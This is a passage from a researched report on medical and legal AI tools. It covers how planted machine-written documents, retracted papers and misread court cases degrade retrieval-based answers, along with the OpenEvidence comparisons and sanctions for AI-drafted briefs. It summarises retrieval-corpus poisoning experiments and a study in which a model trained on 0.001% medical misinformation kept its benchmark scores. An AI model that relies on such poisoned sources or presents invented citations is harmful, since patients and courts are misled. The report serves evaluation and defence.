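| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Machine-written document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
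| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The first column rests on only 27 answers per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the effect of the documents is far too large to be explained that way. GPT-5 was among the most accurate models with a helpful page, but in the last column it was misled almost as easily as the others. Some machine-written documents reduced accuracy less than ordinary harmful pages did. With the mildest types, GPT-4.1 was right in more than 60% of cases.

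Models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than other falsehoods. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 70.3% of the time when given a harmful page on that subject, compared with 19.2% when given the most damaging type of machine-written page. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. This would fit the low acceptance of forum rumours in the Mount Sinai study, since models may more easily reject claims already well known to be false.

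The researchers also varied the user's phrasing. One version expressed belief in the treatment ("My doctor told me that..."), and another expressed doubt ("I've heard that... I don't believe that. Right?"). Depending on whether the treatment worked, either version could lean towards the right or the wrong answer. These are GPT-4.1's results on the general questions:

| Document supplied | User leans towards the right answer | Neutral | User leans towards the wrong answer |
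|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful page | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful page | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

A user's mistaken belief reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy most when the model had no document, and a helpful page removed most of the effect. The prompts that state the user's belief also mention a doctor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's opinion from that of the doctor's authority. Amirshahi and colleagues describe the effect of phrasing as the same across models and sets of questions, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with a helpful page about COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the user leaned toward the correct answer and 95.8% when the user leaned toward the wrong one.

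According to the paper's summary, adding helpful evidence can preserve a system's robustness, but how much it helps depends on the proportions of helpful and harmful documents. On the general questions, when the user leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 was correct only 1.7% of the time if given the most damaging type of document alone. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second, still far below the 92.5% the model achieved with no documents. Order mattered much less here than in the experiment by Han and colleagues, and the small difference was in the opposite direction.

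GPT-4.1 often scored 100% when eight of the ten passages were helpful. When only two were helpful and the other eight were of the most damaging type, it scored about 4% on the general questions, even when the user leaned toward the correct answer.

When a ranking program chose the ten passages instead, about 94% of those it picked for the general questions were machine-written and misleading. GPT-4.1 then answered 13.0% of neutral questions correctly. The collection was unusually contaminated, with 1,374 of its 1,778 documents (77%) machine-written. An ordinary medical corpus would contain far fewer, but the ranking program selected them disproportionately often. A determined author also needs to fill only the top few places for one question, whether the page gives medical information or promotes an investment.

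### Retracted papers without their notices

Unlike a planted document, a retracted paper has a public record showing that it should not be relied on. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested whether that record reaches users. They chose the ten most cited retracted articles and five of the most recently retracted as of May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical.

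For each article, they asked nine free tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and why. They asked each question twice, between June and September 2025. The table shows how many of the 15 articles each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included without a warning in response to the first two.

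| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three tools are made for researchers. The team tested OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for health professionals, separately on the articles in its field. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

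For a doctor, the last column matters more than the middle one, because few people ask whether a paper has been retracted unless they already suspect it. A low number in the last column doesn't prove that a tool detected the retraction, because the tool may have left the article out for some other reason. With only 15 articles, small differences between tools mean little. Paid or newer versions may do better.

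A retraction notice has to pass through several systems before it reaches an answer. The journal publishes the notice, often as a separate document, and marks the article on its website. It should also update the article's record at Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. PubMed links its entry for the article to the notice. A company that runs a search tool must then fetch the change and attach it to the right entry in its index.

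A retraction notice can fail to reach the model in several ways. The company may have copied the article before the retraction and not refreshed its copy. If the copy came from a university repository or an author's website, it may lack the identifier needed to match it to the notice. Even when the index records the retraction, the system may pass the model only a paragraph from the middle of the paper, without the notice.

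Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools did badly partly because they rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with PubMed, but their experiment could not separate this cause from errors in the models' reasoning. Delays in updating the databases cannot fully explain the results, since the tools also mishandled famous old cases. The sample included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

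### What retraction checks, source records and warnings can catch

The most direct defence against retracted papers is to look up every cited paper in Crossref or PubMed before showing the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. They point out that developers cannot remove a retracted finding from a trained model, so a check on the finished answer is more realistic. A research tool could exclude retracted papers by default. A general chatbot should probably keep them but label them as retracted, because a user may be studying the history of a fraud.

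Such a check is easy to run, but it catches only cited papers that a journal has already retracted. It would miss a meta-analysis that includes Boldt's starch trials, and it would have missed the bixonimania preprints before they were withdrawn.

A provenance record lists each passage's source, author and retrieval time. It would have helped more with bixonimania, because it could have shown that the evidence for the disease came from two unreviewed papers by an author with no other publications. Limiting the corpus to trusted publishers would also have excluded those preprints. Neither measure would catch the false sentence in a discharge note. The record would correctly list a hospital as the source, which might make the sentence more convincing.

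A developer can add a warning to any system's prompt without information about the source. But a general warning doesn't identify which claim is false. A stronger one may also make the model discount sound evidence, so a fair test must count how often the model rejects true claims. In the altered-trial experiment by Mo and colleagues, the instruction to be sceptical had only a modest effect.

According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose teaching models to recognise false health claims by training them on examples. This seems most likely to help with familiar myths, which models already resist fairly well.

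Another approach checks the content of the answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Alber and colleagues, who corrupted 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. The model produced more harmful text, but its scores on standard tests did not change. The researchers then compared its answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

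The second figure would be lower in a setting where harmful answers are rarer. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the method flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if a hospital's system gave 10,000 answers, of which 100 were harmful, the method would catch about 92 of the harmful answers and also flag about 2,090 harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 24 flagged answers for each harmful one they found.

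## OpenEvidence and the value of selected sources

A developer can restrict what the system can retrieve instead of checking its answers afterwards. OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, works this way. In 2026, two research teams reached opposite conclusions about whether its answers are better than those of general-purpose models.

### The product and its evidence grades

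OpenEvidence is free for verified medical professionals and carries advertising. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, each answer cites the underlying research, and the company formed content partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2025. The company has published little about how the system works. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenEvidence's corpus as a proprietary index of peer-reviewed biomedical literature.

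An index of selected sources leaves out forum posts and promotional pages, but it can still contain retracted papers. OpenEvidence did poorly at identifying these in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues. An index of only journal articles also lacks drug labels.

The public figures on OpenEvidence's use come from the company. Fierce Healthcare gives a figure of 915,000 verified US clinicians as of July 2026, including nurses and physician assistants. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of early studies, repeats the company's claim that more than 40% of US physicians, about 400,000, consult the platform daily. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, cited the 40% figure in a draft paper. They removed it after a reviewer objected to treating company claims as epidemiological facts, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published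 with the paper.

Contrary Research also states that the platform gives no response when the research on a question is inconclusive. When the NYU team tested it with 100 real clinical queries, the platform declined to answer between 1% and 3% of them. Since research is inconclusive on many clinical questions, Contrary Research's claim is probably too strong.

OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade on 10 July 2026. The company claims in its press release that the feature grades, in real time, the quality of the published evidence that each answer cites and uses (OpenEvidence, 2026). The feature starts with a gradeable claim and produces a letter grade. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company calls it a complement to traditional evidence synthesis and "a starting point".

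No independent test of EvidenceGrade appears to be public yet, and both 2026 comparisons used versions of the product from before the launch. A useful test would compare EvidenceGrade's letter grades with expert panels' GRADE ratings for the same claims. It would also have to check whether the evidence fits the patient.

### Approved domains and a single guideline

Masanneck and colleagues tested source selection more directly by running the same systems with and without limits on where they could search. They used 130 questions from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), half factual and half about patient cases. Three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, answered each question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only aan.com and neurology.org. OpenEvidence answered the same questions from its own index. Two neurologists rated the answers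 without knowing which system produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, approved domains |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, in the same range as the two stronger Perplexity models.

For safety, the type of error matters more than the number of correct answers. The neurologists rated an answer "wrong" if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful, and "inaccurate" if it had smaller faults. Sonar gave wrong answers 11.7% of the time when it used the open web, and restricting it to approved domains cut that rate by about a third. The two stronger models gave almost as many wrong answers with the restriction as without it, so nearly all of their improvement came from answers that would otherwise have been rated "inaccurate".

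An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025), found that retrieval improved accuracy on neurology questions, but the systems still produced potentially harmful answers and did worse on cases than on factual questions. Even the best system, a version of GPT-4o with access to only the relevant guidelines, was correct about 87% of the time, so a model can have the right document and still apply it badly to a patient.

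The experiment also favoured the approved domains, because the questions came from guidelines that the AAN publishes on those same sites. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they had partly paraphrased the questions, that no system came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did similarly well with a much wider index. They propose restricting the search to European guidelines while still asking the AAN questions. Until someone tries that, the results show only that a system does better when its approved sources contain the answer, not what happens when a doctor asks something those sources don't cover.

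*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used a still narrower corpus, the German guideline on oral cavity cancer. The researchers wrote 50 questions from the guideline and asked five models to answer them with and without access to it. Their retrieval system divided the guideline into short passages, searched them by wording and meaning, and gave the model the five best matches. The right passage was among those five 92% of the time.

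Three surgeons scored the answers. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore relied less on the surgeons' scores and added an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which compared each answer with the guideline's own answer. The next table gives the judge's results. A "false claim" here is one that contradicts the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invents specifics.

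| Model | Accuracy gain with guideline (1–5 scale) | Answers with a false claim, without guideline | Answers with a false claim, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance, but false claims fell by a large amount for every model. On 25 further questions, the rate of false claims fell from 32% to 1%. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the judge's higher scores.

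The size of the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged false claims in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers and 5.3% of Qwen3's when neither model had the guideline, compared with 7.3% for a version of GPT-5 that had it. Their later ratings were much closer to the judge's, so the surgeons may have been too lenient at first. The judge also treated the German guideline as the standard, and may have counted advice that follows another country's guideline as false. The guideline dates from March 2021, so a high score means agreement with it but not necessarily with current evidence.

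Both experiments found that weaker models gained the most accuracy from selected sources. These results don't show that strong models can safely search the open web, because guideline questions seldom lead a system to a planted page. Such pages misled even GPT-5 in the test by Amirshahi and colleagues. A restricted corpus can keep them out even if it adds little to the average score.

### 4,979 references that exist

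Every OpenEvidence answer includes citations. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cited references were real. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They found no confirmed fabrications, though three abstracts had attribution errors. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

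This is good evidence that the product rarely invents papers. But Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references support the clinical claims. A system that recommended starch for sepsis and cited 33 genuine trials in surgical patients would have passed their audit. A system would also have passed if it cited a trial as evidence for the opposite of its result, or left out the condition under which a dose applies.

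Checking whether the sources support an answer takes far more work. Someone has to separate the answer into claims, open the article cited for each one, and decide whether its patients, treatment and result match the claim. At two minutes per reference, the audit would have taken about 166 hours, and a doctor checking a single answer would need more than an hour.

The German study shows why this check is needed even with a sound corpus. When the models had the guideline, which was the only document they could cite, the share of citations that pointed to a place in the retrieved passages ranged from 51% to 89% across models.

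### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published the NYU team's comparison of three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot attached to a long-established medical reference work. The general models performed better. Soon afterwards, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvidence performed better than three general models on a set of questions they call Real-POCQi. Both teams had physicians judge answers to real clinical queries without telling them which system had written each answer.

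| | NYU study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | 100 that clinicians sent to NYU Langone's in-house GPT | 620 that physicians sent to OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence | February 2026, through the website | June 2026, through a software interface (API) |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
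| Method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 on four qualities | Two answers compared on five qualities |

In the NYU study, the general models Gemini, GPT and Claude averaged 3.62, 3.54 and 3.52. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17, about the same as the free AI summaries in Google Search, at 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

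The systems did not differ significantly in how often graders flagged an answer as harmful, though 100 queries are too few to detect a difference in rare errors. Graders could also add notes to low scores. The researchers sorted these notes by type of error and counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information for OpenEvidence, compared with 10 for the three general models combined. Because the notes were optional, these counts are only weak evidence of a difference.

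Feng and colleagues report a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Against GPT-5.5, graders judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, less accurate 14.7% of the time, and about equal in the rest. Its overall lead in accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when only "much better" and "much worse" ratings counted. A preference for one answer also doesn't show that it is safe, because the better of two answers may still be wrong.

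OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was 38.8 points, for source quality, although the graders saw only the text of the answers and not the citations. A second group of graders, who did see the citations, gave it a lead of 59.3 points. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is long enough to notice a famous journal but not to read the article, so the ratings do not supply the evidence missing from the citation audit.

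### Why the results might differ

Each team took its queries from the same type of product that performed best in its comparison. Clinicians may send different questions to a general chatbot than to a literature search tool, and each type of system may be better at the questions it usually receives.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria written by physicians. In the NYU study, GPT scored 88.0% on these questions and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. But the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy by 14.1 points on 187 HealthBench questions.

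One difference between the studies is when they tested OpenEvidence. The NYU team collected OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in September 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. Feng and colleagues used the June 2026 version of OpenEvidence, after nine more months of development.

The choice of grader also affects scores. The first version of the NYU paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025), used GPT-4.1 as the only HealthBench judge and reported a score of 74.3% for OpenEvidence. Reviewers objected that an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's models on OpenAI's test. The team replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models it was comparing. OpenEvidence's score then dropped by almost 12 points, apparently for the same answers.

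Feng and colleagues had models repeat their physicians' comparisons and found the models unreliable as judges. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a panel of three models ranked the four systems in an order almost unrelated to the physicians'. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reuses the 620 queries to study this self-preference. Still, the model judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so automated grading alone probably does not explain OpenEvidence's low HealthBench score at NYU.

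The way each team obtained the answers may have contributed. The NYU team queried OpenEvidence by hand through its website because it had no public API. Feng and colleagues used an API to avoid the formatting errors and missing text that copying from the web page can cause. If the NYU answers had such faults, those faults would have lowered OpenEvidence's score for clarity, the quality on which it did worst.

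### Interests and objections

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU paper and apologise. The company alleged a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It claimed that the NYU team had asked for an API to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The paper's 2025 version lists his shares in three companies and his consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

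The company also objected that general models may have been trained on HealthBench and on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions. This is reasonable for those two tests, but it does not apply to the 100 clinical queries, which had never been public. The team came to treat the physicians' scores on those queries as its main evidence. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The team had released its scoring guide and sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

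OpenEvidence was much more directly involved in Real-POCQi. It helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the result.

The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured the product more strongly, but physicians without accounts also preferred it for accuracy, by 22.6 points. Familiarity may therefore explain some of the lead but not all of it. This comparison cannot rule out bias in who chose to respond.

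The NYU study supports only the narrow conclusion that 12 physicians preferred the general models' answers to questions from one hospital's chatbot. It tested OpenEvidence as its website presented it in February 2026. Real-POCQi supports another narrow conclusion, that physicians who answered the company's survey preferred the company's June 2026 answers to questions from its own users. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre and took part in neither study, similarly uses the tools for different kinds of question. He told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence and takes a tricky case to a general model.

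Neither comparison isolates the effect of selected sources. OpenEvidence differs from the general models in its underlying model, instructions and layout as well as its corpus, and the general models could search the web in both studies. The neurology and German experiments are better evidence of that effect because they changed only the sources. None of the four studies measured patient outcomes, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, considers the evidence insufficient to claim that any of these systems improves them.

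## Legal research tools and the misreading of real cases

The audit of OpenEvidence established that its references existed, but nobody checked whether they supported the clinical claims. Citations in court get that check more often, because a judge or opposing lawyer may read the cited case and object that it doesn't support the argument. Court decisions therefore record in detail how an answer can cite real documents and still be wrong.

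### Kinds of false citation

An invented case is one that no court decided. The best-known examples come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim in which two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris.

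An invented quotation attributes to a real case words that the court never wrote. A lawyer misrepresents a case by claiming that the court decided something it did not, though the case is also real and its name, date and page number may all be right.

These errors need different checks. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide them into five types and report how many of each GPT-5 found when it could search legal databases and the web.

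| Error | What a checker needs | Errors GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | A citation lookup | 97.1% |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion with its official page numbers | 18.2% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | A reading of the opinion | 84.0% |

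*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test set of 4,499 citations, mostly from excerpts of federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots. The researchers planted the errors themselves. About a quarter of the citations contained an error, and the paper cautions that this is not the rate in real documents. GPT-5 did badly at checking page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. It also missed about one in six misrepresented cases. The percentages don't show how many sound citations it wrongly flagged, which matters a great deal to a court deciding whether to use such a checker.

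### What retrieval fixes

A closed-book model writes a citation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that resembles its training data. Legal citations follow a rigid format, so a made-up one is easy to produce and looks convincing. A RAG tool can instead copy the citation from a retrieved document, and its software can block links to any case missing from the database. This prevents most invented cases.

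Looking up a citation in a legal database works as a check only while the database contains no invented cases. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, at first loaded the full text of the fake and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image. Judges can also introduce fake cases by accident. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose AI-assisted order had cited a non-existent decision.

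Retrieval does much less to prevent misreading. A judge usually sets out the facts, both sides' arguments, the lower court's ruling and several earlier cases before giving a decision. Any of those passages may resemble the user's question more closely than the sentence that contains the decision. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, two RAG tools launched in late 2023. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the judge was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as though it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's highest court had struck it down.

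Similarity of wording also does not indicate a court's rank. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not cited the earlier case.

Retrieval should reduce invented quotations somewhat, because a model given the opinion can copy the words exactly. But it can still paraphrase a passage and put quotation marks around the result. Developers could catch this with a simple text search for the quoted words, if the system has the whole opinion.

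### The Stanford study of 2024

Those examples come from a Stanford-led study that tested the publishers' marketing claims. LexisNexis, which owns Lexis, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their questions publicly before running them. They could not then quietly drop questions on which the tools did well. There were 202 questions of four types:

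- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions about a particular place or time, such as points on which appeals courts disagree or the law has recently changed
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote an opinion

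The team collected the answers between March and May 2024 and scored each one by hand, first for correctness. An answer was correct if it was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question, and incorrect if it contained any false information. The third possible rating was a refusal.

Correct answers then received a second score, for groundedness. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. This standard is stricter than the usual one in computer science, because even a faithful summary of a case counts as misgrounded if the case is from the wrong jurisdiction.

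The researchers used the two scores to sort answers into three categories. An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or is correct but has no citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers 62% of the time and hallucinated on more than one question in six, almost as often as it was accurate. GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated more than any of the three tools. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less than GPT-4 partly because they attempted fewer questions. When they did give a direct answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy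 than GPT-4.

Length probably explains part of the gap in hallucination rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a single false statement made an answer count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, roughly 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. On that rough estimate, which ignores refusals, length accounts for about half the gap.

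False premises and unsettled law don't seem to have made the test unfairly hard, since accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions and hallucinations were common even in general research. But the questions weren't sampled from what lawyers ask, so the 17% and 33% rates don't estimate how often lawyers got bad answers in practice.

### Whether the results still apply

Charlotin argues in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that the study is "old and outdated", and that it is foolish to cite it against the companies in 2026. He points out that it was behind the technology even when it appeared, and he believes that both legal tools and general models are now much better. He thinks it is just as foolish to claim that current tools never hallucinate, and notes that most companies have stopped doing so. LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" citations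 to "Trustworthy" ones in the title of a blog post.

He is surely right that nobody should quote the 2024 percentages as current. But nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the study on the current versions of Lexis and Westlaw, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved.

The newer independent evidence concerns other systems. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. That rate is per citation, so it cannot be compared with Stanford's rates per answer. The models averaged about ten citations per document. At GPT-5.1's rate, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one wrong citation if errors fell at random.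 Errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower.

Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, has tested how well models write briefs. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Harvey isn't independent, but it has little reason to exaggerate these faults.

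Researchers are also building tests specifically for misrepresentation. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) contains 3,396 claims about real decisions, and a model must classify each one as supported, refuted or not addressed by the decision's text. Some of the false claims add a plausible detail, such as the length of a criminal sentence, that appears nowhere in the decision.

### *United States v. Farris*

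The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with this kind of error in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which raised his recommended sentence, and Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without any disciplinary finding.

Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, in August 2025. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, and CoCounsel wrote a first draft of the brief, which Howe worked on for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way. The judges first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

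The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. One, attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, was about people who merely know of an offence. Another, attributed to *United States v. Washington*, read "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The third, attributed to *United States v. Anthony*, said there was no evidence that the defendant directed or supervised anyone. The judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority, so they ruled out a mix-up between sources.

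The brief also misrepresented both cases. Howe cited *Washington* as a case where the Sixth Circuit had reversed an increase for a leading role on similar facts. But the court had upheld the increase, so the case helped the prosecution. In *Anthony* the court overturned an increase, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants, an issue that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had even conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

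A citation lookup would have caught none of these errors, because the guidelines commentary and both cases exist. Searching the sources for the quoted words would have exposed the three false quotations, but someone had to read the opinions to find out what the court had decided in *Washington* and *Anthony*. Howe admitted that he had not adequately reviewed or verified the draft. The judges also faulted him for letting staff supervise AI-generated work instead of doing it himself or assigning another lawyer.

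The opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and misread it or wrote about the case without retrieving it. Howe conceded that the AI had produced the errors, and he was responsible for them regardless of how they arose.

The judges held that lawyers must verify both the citations and the legal propositions they put before a court, whatever tools they use. Citing the Stanford study, they added that this applies even to products from trusted legal publishers. They did not excuse Howe even though the authorities were real. In another case, described by Charlotin, a lawyer pointed to Lexis+ AI's advertised accuracy in his defense but was still fined $3,500.

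The court removed Howe from the case and denied him pay for the appeal. It also referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. It did not fine him, and it credited him for responding promptly and candidly. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant lost outright. The defendant's lawyer filed false citations three times, according to the National Law Review (2026). The first brief, in June 2025, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that opposing counsel had spotted 13 fake cases and eight real ones with fictitious quotations. Judge Katherine Failla ordered the lawyer to explain himself. His explanation contained a false citation, and he then submitted a proposed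 reply brief that cited another non-existent case.

He told the judge he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, though he admitted he could use legal research tools at a bar library. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in 2026. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that after a clerk found invented quotations in his draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course.

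Failla had to find bad faith before she could impose sanctions on her own initiative. It was enough that the defendant's lawyer knew his methods were very likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether they had, even without proof that he knew the cases were fake. On 5 February 2026 she struck out the defendant's filings and entered default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits.

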